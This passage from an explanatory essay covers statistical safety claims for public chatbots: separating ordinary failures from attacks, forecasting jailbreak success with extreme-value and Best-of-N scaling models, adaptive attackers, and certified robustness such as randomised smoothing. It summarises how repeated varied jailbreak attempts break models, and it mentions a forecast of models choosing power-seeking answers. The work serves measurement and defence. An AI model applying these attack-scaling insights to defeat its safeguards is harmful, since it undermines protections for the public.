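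Because the division depends on causes, identical inputs can fall on different sides of it. A stop sign that is hard to recognise because of rust and peeling paint falls under ISO 21448, but if somebody has put stickers on the sign so that cars will misread it, the same camera image is an attack. Engineers can use this division to decide which team studies a problem, but they could not build a detector that sorts the images by cause.

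The division also leaves some deliberate misuse that neither team clearly covers. For example, some drivers hang a weight on the steering wheel so that the car registers their hands as being on it. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". The weight does not clearly count as a cybersecurity problem either, since nobody has broken into anything. Jailbreaking a chatbot is much the same, because a legitimate user deliberately gets round a safeguard through the controls that the manufacturer provided. Such misuse is the main case for a public chatbot, though marginal for cars, so a developer who copies the division of duties from cars has to assign jailbreaks explicitly to one of the teams.

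### Why the separation has worked for cars and aircraft

Strategic behaviour occurs on roads and in airspace. Researchers have altered stop signs to fool vision models, as in the example Goodfellow uses. Since 2023, aircraft near war zones have often received false satellite-navigation signals (spoofing), which can make them appear many miles from their true position. Engineers still estimate accident rates from ordinary operation.

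They can do so partly because attacks on physical systems don't spread easily. Someone who alters a stop sign has to go to it, and only the cars that pass that sign are at risk. A jailbreak can reach thousands of people on the day somebody posts it.

Cars and aircraft can also respond to many attacks as they would to faults. An aircraft crew that doubts its satellite position can check it against ground radio beacons or an inertial system, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements. If the sources disagree, the crew stops relying on the satellites, whether the cause is a broken receiver or a hostile transmitter. Engineers built much of this redundancy for accidents, but it also limits the damage from attacks. A chatbot has no comparable independent measurement of whether it should answer a question.

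Aviation and public chatbots also differ in who the attackers are. The aviation rules that EASA builds on cover "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", so they can separate attackers from operators by access. Pilots have permission to use the aircraft's systems, and they want to land safely. In airborne collision avoidance, which Werner and colleagues use to test their method, the inputs describe another aircraft, whose pilot also wants to avoid a collision. In a public chatbot, attackers are customers with the same permission as everyone else, so access controls cannot separate them.

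The old arrangement can cover even some deliberate interference, such as spoofing. Much of it seems to be aimed at drones and missiles, and airliners receive the false signals because they happen to be nearby. For airlines, spoofing is then rather like bad weather. It is more common in some regions and isn't tailored to the weaknesses of a particular navigation system, so airlines can map it and plan for it. They could not treat it this way if the people transmitting the signals were studying airliners in order to crash them.

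### What the surviving claim says

For a chatbot, the claim that remains after engineers set attackers aside is conditional:

P(failure | the user is not searching for failures) < r

The claim is that if a user's choice of request does not depend on where the system fails, the probability that a request within the stated domain causes a failure is below r. A complete claim would also specify the model version, the period it covers, the kinds of failure it counts and the confidence level. A claim like this could be made for Zhao's billing-dispute assistant, which has a limit of 2.5% serious failures per conversation.

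The condition is about how people choose their requests, whatever their intentions. The claim therefore excludes users who keep rewording a harmless question, while someone with terrible intentions who types one obvious request and gives up nearly falls within it.

The claim does not limit how many failures the service will have in total, because it does not specify how many users are searching for them. The statistics cannot determine whether a provider may lawfully leave foreseeable misuse out of its claims.

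A chatbot's operator cannot check the claim's condition during operation, as one could check a temperature limit with a sensor, because no instrument shows whether a user is searching for failures. The claim may be true of a million users even if the operator cannot confidently identify them.

### Collecting evidence from a public chatbot

To support the claim, developers need a sample of ordinary requests and a way to recognise failures in the replies. The requests could come from the service's logs or from people who have agreed to let researchers read their conversations.

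Logs are plentiful, but they contain attacks. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 10,000 are hostile, and the true ordinary failure rate is one in a million, or about ten failures a day. Developers run a detector that finds 99% of the hostile requests and delete those from the logs. The hundred that remain are probably among the more skilful attempts, since they got past the detector, so suppose half of them succeed. The cleaned logs then contain about 60 failures a day, and the developers estimate an ordinary failure rate about six times the true one.

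This error at least makes the system look worse than it is. A strict detector can make it look better than it is by removing ordinary requests that resemble attacks. Nurses ask about lethal doses, and novelists ask how poisoners avoid arrest. A model is also likely to make serious mistakes on such requests, either by helping too much or by refusing someone who needs an answer. If eight of the ten ordinary failures come from these requests and the detector removes them all, the estimate falls to a fifth of the true rate.

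It is even worse to decide which users were attackers after seeing the failures. A conversation in which the model gave dangerous help naturally looks suspicious, and if developers attribute every failure to an attacker, the ordinary failure rate is zero by definition. They therefore have to classify users or requests before they see the replies, for instance by having one group of reviewers read only the requests while another judges only the answers.

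Studying people who consent to take part avoids some of these problems. Developers can recruit them without reference to how they use the chatbot and ask them to carry on as usual. A claim of one failure in a million needs three million requests to support it, even if none of those requests fails. Collecting that many would take a month with 10,000 volunteers sending ten requests a day, and longer in practice because requests from the same person are not independent. Volunteers who know somebody may read their messages might also keep quiet about illness, sex or suicidal thoughts, where a bad answer can do the most harm.

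Once the claim is in place, developers have to check that ordinary use has not changed. EASA offers a model in which applicants decide in advance which data to record, which measures to follow, what values to expect and how far those values may move before somebody investigates. Applicants also have to protect the recorded data from corruption. For a chatbot, the measures might include the shares of languages, topics, document types and conversation lengths. If the share of medical questions doubles, the developers can collect new samples and test again.

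Such monitoring detects broad changes in what people ask about well, but it can miss a serious attack. The 10,000 copies of a jailbreak that multiplied the failure rate by a thousand would change any topic's share by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an alarm set at one percentage point would not go off. Developers have to monitor failures directly to detect attacks, and they will find only the failures that their classifiers or reviewers recognise.

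### Combining ordinary use and attacks

If h is the hostile share of requests, the two assessments combine as

overall failure rate = (1 − h) × ordinary failure rate + h × attack success rate.

The table applies this to the same service, with an ordinary failure rate of one in a million and an attack success rate of 10%.

| Hostile share of requests | Ordinary failures a day | Successful attacks a day | Overall failures per million requests |
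|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 101 |

Attacks cause half of all failures when only one request in 100,000 is hostile. In the bottom row, cutting the ordinary failure rate tenfold would reduce the total from 1,010 failures a day to 1,001, while halving the attack success rate would reduce it to 510. A developer who reports only the ordinary rate would accurately describe 99.9% of requests but leave out about 99% of failures.

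This is a good reason to report the two rates separately in a safety case and not to present the ordinary rate as the failure rate of the service. A single average would hide which rate needs work. The ordinary rate is the relevant one for a person who only wants help with a phone bill, but people who might be harmed by what an attacker learns from the chatbot also need to know the failure rate under attack.

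Developers also have to use both rates when they choose defences. The image-classifier defence that Goodfellow describes, with its break-even point of 7.1%, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the defence costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains g points on attacked ones. It reduces the total number of errors if

h × g > (1 − h) × c.

A break-even share of 7.1% means that the defence gains about 13 points under attack (g) for each point it loses in ordinary use (c). Even so, a service that expects attacks in 1% of its requests would make fewer errors without the defence.

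That result depends on counting all errors equally, which Goodfellow does to keep the discussion simple. The assumption is reasonable for mislabelled photographs but poor for chatbots, where an ordinary failure might be a wrong date and a successful attack might produce instructions for a weapon. If an error under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls from 7.1% to about 0.8%. If it does a thousand times as much, the break-even share falls below one hostile request in 10,000.

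The gain g is also uncertain. Goodfellow notes that measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, because a smarter attack than the one tested might lower it further. If a new attack halved the defended classifier's advantage, the break-even share would rise from 7.1% to about 13%. The loss c is easier to measure because it depends on ordinary images, so developers would be comparing a fairly reliable estimate of the loss with an optimistic estimate of the gain.

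Chatbot safeguards have similar drawbacks. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. On the service with ten million daily requests, that is about 10,000 harmless prompts a day. If the developers count each wrongly blocked request as a failure, the safeguard raises the ordinary failure rate from one in a million to about one in a thousand. They may reasonably treat most of these refusals as inconveniences rather than safety failures, but they have to say so in the claim, and refusing someone who describes heart attack symptoms should probably count as a failure. Either way, they have to measure the ordinary failure rate again after adding a safeguard.

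The formula is least reliable for prediction, because h can rise with the system's vulnerability, as Goodfellow warned. Suppose the chatbot receives 100 hostile requests a day and 1% of them succeed, so one attack succeeds each day. Then somebody publishes a jailbreak that works half the time. With h fixed, the formula gives 50 successes a day. But the news also attracts new attackers, and if hostile requests rise to 1,000 a day, 500 will succeed.

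The ordinary failure rate stays at one in a million throughout this episode, so the conditional claim remains true. The developers can still use it to compare versions of the model and to tell ordinary users what to expect, but not to forecast the total number of failures.

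## Treat attack attempts as draws from a second distribution

To forecast the total number of failures, developers would also need to know how often attacks will succeed. Some researchers try to estimate this by sampling, much as testers do for ordinary use. They collect or generate many attack attempts, treat them as draws from a distribution A, separate from the distribution D of ordinary requests, and measure how the system responds. The domain definition would then contain both D and A, and developers could claim, for example, that 100,000 attempts drawn from A have less than a 5% chance of producing at least one success.

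The attempts of many jailbreakers might add up to a fairly steady rate, as burglaries do. Each burglar chooses which houses to enter, but there are enough burglars that insurers can estimate how many burglaries a city will have next year.

Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks and all of them fail. By the 3/p rule, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of attempts succeed, which still allows almost 300 successes in 100,000 attempts. To make a stronger claim from the same 1,000 attempts, they have to learn more from each one than that it failed.

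### How close each attempt came

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get this extra information from the randomness of a model's replies, which gives each query its own probability of failure. They call this the query's elicitation probability, and testers can estimate it by sending the query many times. If a query's elicitation probability is one in 10,000, a tester who sends it once will almost certainly see a refusal and cannot tell the query apart from one that never works.

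Such queries are common, at least for small open models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, 74% produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

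Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a set of n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply if somebody sends each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

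These three measures can differ greatly. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is tiny and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues found cases where the aggregate risk was high although no single query elicited the behaviour often.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

All three quantities depend heavily on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which a small test set will probably miss. With 1,000 test queries, testers can roughly estimate the elicitation probability that one query in 1,000 reaches, but for a service that will receive 100,000 hostile queries, they want the elicitation probability that one in 100,000 reaches.

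Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient upper tail. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

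log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set by least squares. To forecast the score that one query in n will reach, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(log n + b)/a. Finally, they convert the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In the following invented example, testers have measured the first two rows and extrapolated the rest.

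| Number of queries (n) | Elicitation probability that one query in n reaches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | −0.14 |

Each tenfold increase in n adds 0.69 to the score, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the probability. Testers who send each of their 1,000 queries once will almost certainly see no failure, but the line predicts that the most effective of 100,000 similar queries will cause a failure one time in ten.

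The example also shows how sensitive the method is to chance. If the second row had happened to be one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about one in 90. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts from only ten scores depend on which queries happen to be in the test set, and that the set may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They chose the Gumbel distribution by analogy with the way a language model's prediction error falls during training. The analogy makes the choice plausible but does not prove it correct, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

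### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries asking for information about making or handling it. The researchers discarded queries that contained the answer's key term, which an attacker would not know. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic trained them, all of which are now old.

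For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set, not just the highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
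| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on every measure. It underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a system look safer than it is. Larger test sets also reduced the average error for worst-query risk, from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

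Even so, an average error of 1.7 means that a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts of the worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast before a release cannot know whether it is among the 72%.

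Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one exact sentence, which takes little compute, but an attacker would accept any wording of the answer. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error in the worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most effective query would work more than half the time in 75% of cases. This result is more relevant to jailbreaks, but it covers 10,000 queries in total and only substances for which no query in a sample of 100 had worked half the time.

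Sampling whole replies takes many tries to produce a rare output. *Estimating Tail Risks* needs fewer samples because it alters a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common. It samples from this unsafe version and corrects for the alteration with weights, as Uesato and colleagues did in their guided search. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many. But the paper also found that innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a test set has to include the phrasings that people will use.

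### When the test set lacks a kind of attack

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show mathematically in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* where the forecast errors come from. Part of the error is noise. The highest test scores tend to be rarer than the method assumes, so a line through ten of them comes out too high on average. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The true tail may also curve away from the line in either direction.

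The most serious errors arise when attackers use a kind of query missing from the test set. Suppose one attack in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that works very well. A test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 attempts after release will contain about ten. The line then describes only the other attacks, even if it fits them well.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that the dataset labeled toxic. They forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to make a forecast for 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues extrapolated much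 further, but to queries that the same model had written from the same instructions. People probably send more varied queries. An offensive first word is a mild failure, and the forecasts might be more or less accurate for replies that give dangerous instructions.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model, because a better formula won't fix the forecast if common inputs give little information about rare ones. They repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model so that forecasts from the test set are accurate, while discouraging any change that raises the risk. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a median factor of 3.3. For jailbreaks, developers would presumably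 still need to train on examples of each rare kind of attack, and they can't have examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Why repeated attempts can follow a power law

Attackers can also make many attempts at one request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues measured how success grows with the number of attempts. They made up to 10,000 randomly varied attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. With varied attempts, they broke 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

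If R is the share of requests broken after N attempts, the results roughly followed a power law,

−log R ≈ aN^(−b),

with constants a and b that depended on the model. Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the results after 7,200 or 10,000. The forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

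In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that a power law is surprising here. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability θ, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially with N, much faster than a power law. They confirmed that individual requests behave this way. The power law appears only in the average over many requests, because θ varies so much between requests.

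The Beta distribution makes this easy to calculate. It describes a quantity between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1). When α is below 1, the density piles up near zero, which means that many requests have a very small chance of success. To find the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, average (1 − θ)^N over this distribution. The extra factor simply changes β to β + N in the density, so the integral has an exact answer:

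share unbroken = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The first bracket does not depend on N, and for large N the second is close to N^(−α), so the unbroken share falls roughly as N^(−α).

This also follows without the integral. After N attempts, nearly all the requests likely to break have broken, and most of those left have a success probability below about 1/N. Under the Beta distribution, the share of requests with a probability below a small t is proportional to t^α. Setting t = 1/N gives a share proportional to N^(−α).

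The table compares two sets of requests in which 10% of first attempts succeed. In one, θ follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5. In the other, θ is exactly 10% for every request.

| Attempts per request | Unbroken if θ varies | Unbroken if θ is always 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 55% | 35% |
| 100 | 20% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 2% | practically none |

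With α = 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts reduces the number of unbroken requests to a tenth. Measuring only the first attempt would not distinguish the two sets, even though one is far more resistant to repeated attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears if and only if the density of θ near zero behaves like a power of θ. Requests that succeed easily don't affect the exponent. This also explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed, in which the success rate of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose faster than any power law. Every request in the set succeeded within the available attempts, so there were no very hard requests left to slow the rise.

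### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

Hughes and colleagues fitted a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic scales, a method with statistical weaknesses. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent, and that some points are noisier than others. Some fitted lines also predict success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate α and β directly from the number of successes on each request, and make further attempts on the requests that have proved hardest. Their forecasts were closer to the true rates on harmful requests, mathematics problems and programming tasks.

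*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Beta model with a further shortcut. It estimates α, measures the share of requests that survive n attempts, and multiplies that share by (n/N)^α to estimate the share that would survive N. If 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 6% should survive 1,000.

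They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000, testing three kinds of attack on two models. The average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points. It underestimates the success rate after more attempts because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 attempts will never succeed. In one comparison, the true rate was 92.6%, the Beta model predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

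Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. A developer who compares two versions of a safeguard by first attempts alone could likewise choose the one that fails sooner when attackers keep trying.

They write that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly. If the number of attempts rises a hundredfold, 10% of the requests that were still unbroken stay unbroken when α is 0.5, and 63% when it is 0.1. A defender would want a small α, because a group of requests then stays unbroken through many attempts.

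### The dispute over the curve

Researchers have since disagreed about whether a power law is the right curve at all. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that strong attacks on weaker models produce a faster, exponential fall in the share unbroken:

share unbroken ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The constant μ depends on the safest request in the population. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the attack has at least a 1% chance of succeeding per attempt on even the safest request, μ is about 0.01, and after 1,000 attempts the exponential factor alone reduces the share of requests still unbroken to less than one in 20,000. In the experiments, this share followed the power law for a strong OpenAI model under attack, but not for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

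Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and this account of the exponential fall. In an experiment with 400 requests and up to 10,000 attempts at each, the exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 once N reached the hundreds. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer requests very close to zero, which produces a slowly rising exponent. Biroli fitted both curves to the first 100 attempts on two models and extrapolated them to 10,000. The new curve's predictions of the share unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, and the Beta curve's by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

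According to Biroli, the exponential fall may come from the size of the test set. In a set of 400 requests, one is the hardest to break. Once the other 399 have almost certainly broken, the average depends on that one, whose chance of surviving falls exponentially. Any finite set must eventually behave this way if every request in it has some chance of breaking, so an exponential fall in a benchmark does not prove that a model has no nearly safe requests.

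Testing a larger set of requests should help explain the exponential fall. If the fall reflects a minimum failure rate that all requests share, it should begin after about the same number of attempts however many requests researchers add. If it reflects the size of the set, it should begin later in larger sets, which is what Biroli found by comparing random subsets of different sizes. This supports the second explanation for the models Biroli tested, which had 3 to 9 billion parameters, but Halder and colleagues could still be right about the stronger attacks they studied.

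Biroli's results also have weaknesses. Most of the attempts varied the input in a way that requires access to the model's internals, which a chatbot user does not have. When people checked replies from one of the models, they found that only 14% of those the main automatic judge had flagged were harmful. Biroli repeated the forecasts with a stricter judge, and the new curve still did better than the Beta curve.

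*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits another curve, a saturating exponential, to success against the attacker's computing resources. The choice of curve matters most when extrapolating far beyond the data. If 20% of requests survive 100 attempts, a power law with an exponent of 0.5 predicts that 2% will survive 10,000, while an exponent of 2 predicts 0.002%. On a benchmark of 159 requests, that means about three survivors or none.

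The formulas also require genuinely different attempts. Otherwise, as *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes, a calculation for N attempts does not describe an attacker's real chance of success.

### Attackers who do not adapt

In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues consider only "non-adaptive adversaries", who do not change their queries in response to the model, and they assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, but note that a trial cannot account for changes over time.

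The research on repeated attempts has the same restriction. Kazdan and colleagues assume that each request keeps a fixed probability of success and explicitly exclude jailbreaks that adapt to earlier replies. Biroli excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step.

Learning a little from each failure can make an attacker much more likely to succeed eventually. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. If that chance never changes, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If each failure teaches the attacker enough to make the next attempt 5% more likely to succeed than the last, the chance of at least one success rises to 93%. Testers who measured only the first few attempts would hardly notice the difference between these two attackers.

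The distribution A also depends on who writes the attacks. Jones and colleagues compared queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with queries written by the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, Sonnet's best query worked better than Haiku's best, and Sonnet's advantage grew with the number of queries. A forecast based on Haiku's queries would have been too low for an attacker using Sonnet. For a public chatbot, A would have to represent everyone who might attack it, including people using tools that do not exist yet.

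These methods also take the number of attempts as given, so developers still wouldn't know the hostile share h even if they could forecast the success rate perfectly.

Forecasts of danger are more reliable than forecasts of safety when attackers adapt. Adaptive attackers can send the same queries as non-adaptive ones, so if 100,000 simple queries will probably produce dangerous instructions, attackers who learn from their failures can probably get them in 100,000 attempts or fewer, unless the provider blocks them or repairs the model first. Developers who get such a forecast have good reason to delay a release. But a forecast that all 100,000 queries will fail covers only people who send queries of that kind.

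Developers can also use the forecasts to plan their own searches for failures. Jones and colleagues tested whether they could use forecasts to predict which of two models would find the more effective query for the same computing cost, when the model that wrote better queries was also more expensive to run. Predictions based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based predictions were right 79% of the time.

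After release, developers could track the highest elicitation probability among recent queries. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would give them a warning, possibly before anyone has received a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts from live data in this way to make them less vulnerable to changes in the distribution. The warning will come too late if a new jailbreak works the first time somebody sends it.

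The assumptions are easier to defend when nobody is searching for failures. Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses use to make a model act as, say, a sales or medical assistant. They forecast the highest probability, across these sets, that the model would choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that increased its own power. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Developers could use such forecasts to extend claims about ordinary use to far more requests than they can test.

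## Require correct behaviour on every input in a stated set

Forecasts based on sampled attacks go wrong when attackers try something not in the samples. Developers could instead claim that no input in a stated set S makes the system fail. This worst-case claim holds however people choose inputs from S. Developers then define the domain by S alone, without specifying how often each input occurs.

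### What a worst-case claim adds

Under an average claim, an input drawn from the distribution D has a small probability of falling in the failure set F. Under a worst-case claim, no input in the stated set S is in F, so the failure probability is zero under every distribution on S, including one an attacker designs after months of study. If exactly one of a million prompts fails, an average claim of "one in a million" can be true, but the worst-case claim for those million prompts is false.

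When a model's replies are partly random, developers can claim that every input in S has a failure probability of at most ε. An attacker who tries N inputs from S then has at most an N × ε chance of succeeding at least once. This holds even if the attacker learns from earlier replies, because the limit applies to every input in S. If ε is one in a million, the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds is at most 0.1%.

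A single counterexample refutes a worst-case claim, such as the claim that a model refuses every version of a request, even if the model's average refusal rate is high. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) looked for counterexamples to the safety claims in the system cards that developers wrote to describe the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both models refused more than 95% of the unmodified test prompts. But among 1,836 altered versions of 97 prompts, automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to comply after refusing the original. People still had to confirm each case.

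Random tests cannot prove that no counterexample exists, so testers need to check every input in S or find a mathematical proof that covers S without testing each input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. A computer testing a trillion strings per second would need about 10⁸⁸ seconds to check them all, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

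### Small changes to sampled examples

Researchers who study image classifiers usually settle for a compromise. They draw an image x from D and let the attacker change it in any way that keeps it within a fixed distance r of the original. They then measure

the probability, over x drawn from D, that the classifier labels every image within distance r of x correctly.

The guarantee covers the worst case over changes to an image, but only the average over starting images, so it still depends on the sampling assumption. As with robust accuracy, an attacker who can start from any photograph will pick an easy one. The figure is more informative about an attacker who has to disguise one particular stop sign.

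Goodfellow explains that researchers adopted distance limits mainly because they needed the right label for each altered image to score a classifier, and asking people to label every one is slow and expensive. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so researchers can reuse the original's label. For this purpose, the permitted distance should be as large as possible without changing the right label, even if people can see the alteration.

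Goodfellow calls the resulting contest a "toy game". It is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but it does not model real security problems, in which attackers have no reason to respect the distance limit. The choice of distance measure also matters. One classifier of handwritten digits withstood months of public scrutiny when attackers could change each pixel by only a limited amount. Other researchers then broke it with attacks that instead limited the total change across all pixels. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple solution to the game would also protect against attacks outside it, and described the outcome by 2018 as disappointing.

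Distance works even less well for defining a set of text inputs. Adding the word "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, and translating the request can replace every word without changing the meaning. Attackers also do not need to hide their changes from the chatbot's owner, as long as the chatbot answers.

### Randomised smoothing

Despite these limitations, researchers can prove exact guarantees within a distance limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do so by adding noise. They take any classifier, give it many copies of an image with random noise on every pixel, and use its most common answer. This "smoothed" classifier provably gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

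R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

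Suppose σ is 0.5 and the original classifier labels 99% of noisy copies "cat" and 1% "dog". Then R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If the classifier labels only 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", R falls to 0.64.

The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies before and after an attacker moves the image by a distance δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the clouds mostly overlap, so the share of each answer cannot change much. With only two possible labels, the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Its share of "cat" answers falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

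Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so engineers estimate it from copies of the input with random noise added, and accept a small probability, which they choose, that the certificate is wrong. Attackers cannot exploit this sampling because the engineers draw the noise themselves.

The table shows results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Correct for every image within the radius | Correct for the unaltered image |
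|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels. Even at half that radius, the method certified correct labels for only 49% of the photographs.

*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies the idea to prompts. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the results. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of no longer working as a jailbreak, at least half of ten copies will fail with 99.4% probability. The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters are changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper instead uses a probability based on known attacks.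 This is more realistic, but the certificate then covers a new attack only if it is about as fragile as the known ones, and a jailbreak in plain English may still work after many character changes.

### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

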